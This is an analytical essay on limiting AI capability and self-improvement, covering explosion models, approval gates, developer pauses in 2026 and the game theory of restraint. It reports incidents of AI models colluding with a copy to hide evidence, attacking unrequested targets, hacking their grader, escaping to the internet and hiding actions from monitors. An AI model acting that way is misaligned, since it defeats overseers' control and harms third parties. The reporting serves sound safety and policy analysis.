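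The evidence doesn't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing power another way.

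#### A limit that changes p

Most models of this feedback assume that enough weak researchers can equal one strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

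An explosion needs fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return, meaning the number of doublings that result from one doubling of cumulative research effort. In the long run

p = 1 + β × (r − 1)

where r is the lower of the two returns and β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. The feedback is therefore explosive only when both returns are above 1.

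Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He derives this from METR's time horizons and task lengths, which suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. He estimates the return on efficiency at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, 49 per cent produced an explosion. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since his data are too poor to support a precise figure.

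In this model, a limit that held the return on efficiency at or below 1 would prevent an explosion, however fast capability grew. Such a limit would lower p, whereas halving k would not. Tadepalli says his central estimate would have to fall by only about 6 per cent, and he suggests that policies to slow AI should prioritise efficiency.

The policy would be harder to carry out than that small figure suggests. On Tadepalli's central estimate, the annual gain in efficiency would have to fall from about 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold. No inspector could tell the two apart, because existing estimates of the annual gain differ by far more. If the true return were 2.52, that return would have to fall by 60 per cent. Governments would also have to restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than hardware. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so it doesn't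 include the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. It also doesn't cover AI that chooses research directions better than any person, or the full automation of research.

### Luuk's case against limiting intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is usually the wrong thing to limit. He defines it as skill at choosing which hypotheses to test, given the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge is what a system can look up without doing experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its present permissions and tools. He combines the three as

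competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

with each factor between 0 and 1. The first term covers new discoveries, the second existing know-how such as a recipe or a checklist, and the third the raw power to act. An autocrat of ordinary ability can do enormous harm through control alone. Archimedes, on the other hand, was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and observation.

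The formula favours Luuk's conclusion before any evidence is considered. Since no factor can exceed 1, the first term is never larger than the second, nor the second larger than the third. Reducing intelligence to zero can therefore remove at most a third of a system's competence, while reducing control to zero removes all of it. Luuk says the formula is meant to track the different routes to impact, not to serve as a calibrated law. It does show that a mediocre system with access to a power grid could be dangerous, and that limiting its intelligence would not help.

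Luuk also argues that to cause a fast catastrophe, a superintelligent system would need to have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn it quickly into control over something important, and use that control to do harm. He expects new knowledge to come slowly wherever it depends on physical experiments, and he thinks institutions can slow the move from knowledge to control by requiring approval for important actions.

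#### The formula and the simulation

In Luuk's simulation, a number β between 0 and 1 represents intelligence. At each step the system picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, it chooses a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r. The advantage of a more intelligent system over a less intelligent one is therefore

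M = (β_high + (1 − β_high) × r) / (β_low + (1 − β_low) × r)

which is formula 5.2 in the paper. Take a superintelligent system with a β of 0.9 and a regular one with a β of 0.1. If half the hypotheses are productive, the first finds them only 1.7 times as fast. If 1 per cent are, it is 8.3 times as fast. As r approaches zero, M approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, and it can never go higher.

The ceiling of 9 depends on the numbers Luuk chose for the two systems. If he had given the regular system a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be 90. The paper does not tie 0.1 to the ability of a real person or machine, so the formula shows that the advantage has a limit but not how large that limit is.

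The simulation contained 100 real hypotheses. Each system started with 70 already confirmed in the two scenarios where most knowledge was available, and with 10 in the other four. Some of the rest became available only after the system had confirmed others. In most scenarios, Luuk added many useless hypotheses as distractions. A test took one unit of time in digital work and 100 units in physical work. In two scenarios, ten important hypotheses needed approval, so testing them took 20 times as long in digital work and five times as long in physical work. He ran every combination 100 times and recorded the average time each system took to make all the gains it could.

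| Scenario | Regular system (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent system (β = 0.9) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no distractions | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8× |
| Most knowledge available, with distractions | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5× |
| Digital work | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital work with approval gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical work | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical work with approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

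Approval gates cut the advantage of superintelligence in digital work from 8.6 to 2.8. They slowed the superintelligent system proportionally more because it wasted little time elsewhere, and Luuk takes this as support for restricting control. He recommends that developers limit models to giving advice by default and require more than one person to approve any critical action.

The gates, Luuk's preferred safeguard, are a kind of rate limit. The simulated systems ended with roughly the same capability at every level of intelligence, and the gates mainly made them take longer to get there, much as halving k does.

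#### What the simulation can't test

The value of β never changes during a run. A system may unlock new hypotheses, which Luuk describes as recursive self-improvement in miniature, but it doesn't become better at choosing among them. The simulation therefore compares systems with fixed levels of intelligence and can't show what happens when a system raises its own. The time needed for each test is also fixed, so no system can invent a faster method of testing, a limitation Luuk acknowledges.

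Luuk's results also give some support to the policy he argues against. Lowering intelligence by cutting β from 0.9 to 0.1 made digital work take 8.6 times as long, while adding approval gates to the superintelligent system made it take 4.9 times as long. Doing both made it take nearly 14 times as long. Physical work took 8.9 times as long with lower intelligence and 1.9 times as long with gates. Luuk concedes that lower intelligence substantially delays progress in every scenario. The effect of the gates depends on the length of the approval delays, and longer ones would have slowed the system more, but the comparison gives no reason to think that limiting intelligence is the weaker measure.

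In reply to the concession, he argues that if a system improves itself quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence faster than it grows, so people must contain it in advance. If it improves slowly enough for people to intervene, they also have time to restrict what it knows and controls. He adds Bostrom's points that stunting a system makes it less useful and that another system could still set off an intelligence explosion.

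The first half of the dilemma is a good argument against waiting, but it applies to every safeguard. A developer can limit intelligence in advance, for example by refusing to train a larger model, just as it can set up approval gates in advance. The second half shows that restrictions on control would work when progress is slow, but not that a limit on intelligence would fail. Luuk's better argument is that a limit on intelligence leaves existing know-how and direct control untouched, so it can't be the only safeguard.

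AI research is also close to purely digital work, where Luuk thinks his argument is weakest because tests may be so fast that experiments no longer hold a system back. Testing an idea about AI takes from minutes, for a small program, to months, for a full training run. How much the need for tests limits a system that improves itself depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on this.

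### Would a machine keep its own limit?

An advanced system might be able to remove an inhibitor or build a successor without one. The usual argument is that it would have reason to, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Bostrom's standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would help it make more paperclips, even though intelligence itself isn't its goal.

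*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) argues that such a machine might hold back from seeking power. Gans starts from an economic model in which the strong can take everything from the weak. The paperclip AI begins with no power. He assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that to gain power it would need a specialist in doing so. That specialist would have its own goal and would soon be stronger than the AI that switched it on. It would then take all the resources for itself, leaving none for making paperclips.

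The paperclip AI would therefore have the same problem with the specialist that people have with the paperclip AI. If it understood this, it would leave the specialist switched off. It might try to design one that handed over its gains and stopped, but Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain its job was done, so it would have a reason to keep gathering power and stay switched on.

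In Gans's model, the AI limits its own power but not its ability to do research, so the result offers little reassurance to anyone who wants a limit on intelligence. The AI readily switches on research specialists, because they don't seize resources and it can withhold resources from them. In practice, power and research ability may be hard to separate, since a research AI might discover a new way to break into computers or persuade people.

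Gans also assumes that the successor will certainly take everything. Suppose instead that it keeps its creator's goal with probability q and would then make R times as many paperclips, and that otherwise it makes none. An AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips should build it if

q × R > 1

If the successor would be 100 times as productive, even a 2 per cent chance that it keeps the AI's goal is enough to justify building it. The AI would hold back only if it thought the risk was very high or the gain modest.

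Gans himself raises the largest exception. If an AI can improve its own mind and keep its original goals, it doesn't need a separate specialist, and the reason for restraint disappears. He says his paper can't determine whether this is possible. Developers often make a new version of a model by training an existing one further, which is closer to modifying a mind than to creating a separate specialist. But further training can also change how a model behaves, so an AI couldn't assume its goals would survive.

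Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), which Luuk cites among the critiques of self-improvement, argues that an AI has a reason not to create a more capable successor if it can't be sure of controlling it. If this is right, an AI might keep a limit on its own intelligence for the same reason that people want to impose one. But the reason lasts only until the AI can solve the problem of control. An AI intelligent enough to build a better one might also be good at giving it the right goals, in which case it would lose its reluctance at about the point where its abilities became most dangerous to us.

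Both arguments also assume an AI that has stable goals and thinks carefully about its successors. There is little evidence that today's models are like this. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This suggests that a model may treat a copy as an accomplice rather than a rival, although a copy is less of a threat than a more capable successor. For now, people decide whether to train the next model, even if the current model would rather not have a successor.

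## Limits that developers set themselves, and competition between them

As long as people decide whether to train the next model, a developer can limit AI by not training it. But by the time a dangerous ability appears, the developer may have already committed money and staff to the next model, and rivals may be close behind. A stopping rule is meant to make that decision earlier. It specifies a danger sign, a test for it, and the response the developer promises to make.

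A developer might promise, for instance, to halt training if a model breaks into a well-defended network in any of 50 attempts. Each part of such a rule can fail. If the warning sign is vaguely defined, the developer can deny that it has appeared. The test can miss even a clearly defined sign, or detect it too late for a response. The developer can also withdraw the promise if nobody else enforces it.

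### Two company frameworks

OpenAI's stopping rule is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could create new ways. OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

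The framework sets no ceiling on capability, because a developer with good enough safeguards may carry on. GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and began to release the model two days later. Astra can still hack, so OpenAI protects the public by making the public version refuse advanced hacking requests and by letting only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities.

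In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

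OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception at least depends on what a rival has done. Anthropic's applies whenever the race is close, however careful the rival is, and a close race is when a developer is most tempted to skimp on safety.

### What developers halted in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026.

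| Developer and month | What it halted | For how long | Did this limit capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Slowed it |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Slowed it |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Slowed part of it |
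| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Slowed it |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No, only deployment |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Slowed it |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | No, only deployment |

OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause. One was the evidence about Astra, so a written threshold did contribute to a halt in training. The other was a July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.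 Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, suspended some of the simulated tasks its models practise on.

The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

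OpenAI decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. A stopping rule therefore needs a test for restarting as well as for stopping, and preferably somebody outside the company to apply it.

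The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra affected only the public. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of reporting by Axios, says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were also debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. These options are very different as inhibitors, because a model kept in the laboratory can still help to build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk.

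Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January, though no incident or threshold had prompted it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the delay as one of several voluntary steps. The company may extend it if its safety work isn't far enough along. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei expects to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

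If capability doubles every D days, a developer that loses d days of work falls short of where it would have been by

1 − 2^(−d/D)

With a doubling time of four months, about the fast end of METR's trend, an 11-day pause leaves a developer 6 per cent behind where it would otherwise have been, and a six-week pause leaves it 21 per cent behind. These are upper estimates, since other research continued during the pauses. They also assume that the developer doesn't work faster afterwards to catch up.

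Anthropic's other step, aimed at recursive self-improvement, bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) cites a METR study in which AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so some of this feedback already exists. But a 14-day wait by itself would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, compared with four to six under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

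### The competition problem

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each agreed to a limit. Each can hold to it or race ahead. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold still gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

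Now suppose that racing ahead alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner couldn't control what it had built.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A now does better by holding too. If B races, A should still race. Either pattern can last, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. If A thinks that B will hold with probability p, holding is the better choice when

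3p + (1 − p) > 2

or p > 1/2. Mutual assurance can now be enough. The developers don't have to punish each other, but each needs good evidence that the other is holding.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to be assured that all of them will keep to a limit. If five rivals decide independently and the limit fails when any one of them races, each must be at least 87 per cent likely to keep to it for there to be an even chance that all five do.

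A penalty works in both cases. If the legal penalty for racing is F, holding is the better choice in the original table whenever F is greater than 1, whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only a fraction q of violations, q × F must be greater than 1, so a regulator that catches one in four violations needs a penalty above 4.

#### What the developers say

The companies' statements mostly match the second table. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their statement that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Amodei likewise calls full recursive self-improvement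 dangerous and ill-advised for any company. If they mean this, they would rather hold than reach superintelligence first and lose control.

OpenAI also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. Altman had already raised the idea, at a staff meeting in September, of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult.

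Such statements are weak evidence, since a company gains from a rival's restraint in either table and so has reason to praise it. Conduct doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic waits 14 days and wants the law to make everyone wait at least 60, and UNN attributes the difference to investors and competition. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to hold and doubted that the others would hold.

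The unilateral pauses are better evidence, because the companies gave something up to make them. They show that a developer will sometimes stop for days or weeks without any promise from its rivals. They don't show that it would stop for a year, and the exception in Anthropic's own policy suggests that it might not.

### Proposals for joint restraint

The broadest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States. No government has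 enacted such a ban. It would limit how intelligent an AI could be, but nobody has a precise way to tell an advanced AI from a superintelligent one.

Other proposals aim for a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, joined an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the phrase in September. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, while training continues. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a lot about those dangers from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

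His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have supervisors on site. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law to work together on safety, since the law ordinarily bars competitors from agreeing to slow product development.

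The evaluators matter most for mutual assurance, because a rival has more reason to believe them than to believe a press release. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and has begun working with them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, supports similar measures. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord could help developers trust one another, but it does little to make racing less attractive because it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty.

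Altman and Brockman propose limits that loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. Their proposal is a level limit defined by comparison with people, though it allows machines well above human level. Altman and Brockman think even a machine with good goals needs a limit, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand.

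They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token when predicting it. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

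Perplexity is easy to calculate and can still measure improvement once models are too capable for METR's tasks. But it is an odd measure for this purpose. People don't normally assign probabilities to the next token, so perplexity doesn't show how far a machine is above them. It can also miss gains from tools, harnesses and training on particular tasks. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it, which helps, but those tests have the usual weaknesses.

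Constantin points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If nobody checks, developers have little assurance that their competitors are complying. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each also still gains by breaking the rules unless there is a penalty.

Amodei calls for both in his second essay, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, use or release. The law would also require resident evaluators and the wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

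Amodei prefers capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety to caps on compute. Unlike a compute cap, these thresholds wouldn't weaken as algorithms improve, but they would rely entirely on testing. He gives no figures for the thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei opposes a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of what people would lose. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing new treatments, scientific discovery and national security.

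The strength of this objection depends on how much a delay reduces the danger. Suppose a one-year delay means losing one year of benefits, and a catastrophe would mean losing the equivalent of N years. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by more than 1/N. If N is 100, a reduction of just over one percentage point is enough. Someone who thinks researchers would learn almost nothing in the extra year should oppose the delay, as Amodei did in 2023. A ban with no end date is much harder to justify this way than a delay of a few months.

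Another objection is that a rival abroad would keep developing AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He hopes for an extra year or two, but a slowdown of that length in the United States alone could use up the whole lead. To preserve the lead, he wants tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's use of data centres in other countries. If these failed, he would need an agreement with China, which he acknowledges an authoritarian government might break in secret.

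Other critics worry about concentrated power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also expects rules for frontier companies to protect those companies from new competitors, which could not afford the lawyers. Amodei's proposed exemption for smaller companies partly answers this, but a small company that caught up would have to pay the full cost of complying just as it became a serious rival. OpenAI also values competition as a check on concentrated power, although it wants common limits too.

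In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a more cautious approach from researchers at the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to build expertise, collect information and protect whistleblowers now, and to avoid heavy regulation until they know more. They advise against large new emergency powers because they see a significant risk that governments will take control of AI development. Clark supports the plan but warns that a determined government could stretch even modest powers. The plan would shorten the time needed to respond to a danger sign, but it would not slow AI in the meantime.

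thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei from the other side. Amodei says that good practices spread when a leading company adopts them, partly because recruits tell rival companies why they turned them down. The blogger replies that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that even its own safety standards are badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. He also concedes that good practices spread to some extent from a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for trying to stay there.

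### Can a state promise to hold back?

Agreements between countries need assurance too, and it is harder to provide. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who expected such a threat might start a war to prevent the United States from getting the AI. Promising never to build a powerful system is a different strategy from promising to limit how a state uses one, but it faces many of the same difficulties.

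One difficulty is that the state making the promise may become much stronger before it has to keep it. Trade, reputation and the threat of retaliation restrain it today, but they might do little to restrain a country with an overwhelming advantage. Its intentions may also change. A new government may take office, or the same officials may become more aggressive once domination looks possible.

States often show that they are sincere by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four ways to do this.

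| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow that puts its reputation at risk | The gain from breaking the promise may be larger |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to mobilise troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
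| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow | The deposit may have to be enormous |

The examples of troops and bases come from research on threats, where paying such costs can show that a state is willing to fight. Sunk costs do not work well as proof of restraint, because an aggressive state would willingly pay any amount smaller than its gain from using its advantage to keep its adversaries calm until it was strong enough. A peaceful state, with less to gain, might not be willing to pay as much. Tying hands or a refundable deposit can work only if the state would lose more by breaking its promise than an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage.

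The United States could instead try to make the harmful action impossible, for example by building AI that can't design new weapons or that refuses to. Adversaries would have to believe both that the known systems have this limit and that there are no secret systems. The first claim is hard to verify without revealing how the systems work, and verifying the second might require close tracking of American computing power. Even a limited AI could make scientific discoveries that people then turned into weapons. It could also help build a successor without the limit, unless each generation refused to do so. Nobody knows how to guarantee that refusal, and such a guarantee might also stop people from correcting a bad goal.

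Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are uncertain. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If the adversary gives each of these three steps an even chance, given the steps before it, it puts the chance of the outcome it fears at one in eight. Diplomacy, published rules for AI systems and limits on who may use them could lower that figure further. None of these measures has to be fully convincing on its own, as long as together they make a preventive war look worse than waiting.

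One advantage of a promise not to build such a system is that other countries could still respond to a violation if they discovered it early. They could impose sanctions or resume their own work, because the state that broke its promise wouldn't yet have the power to make these responses ineffective. The assurance therefore depends on finding a hidden training run in time to respond.
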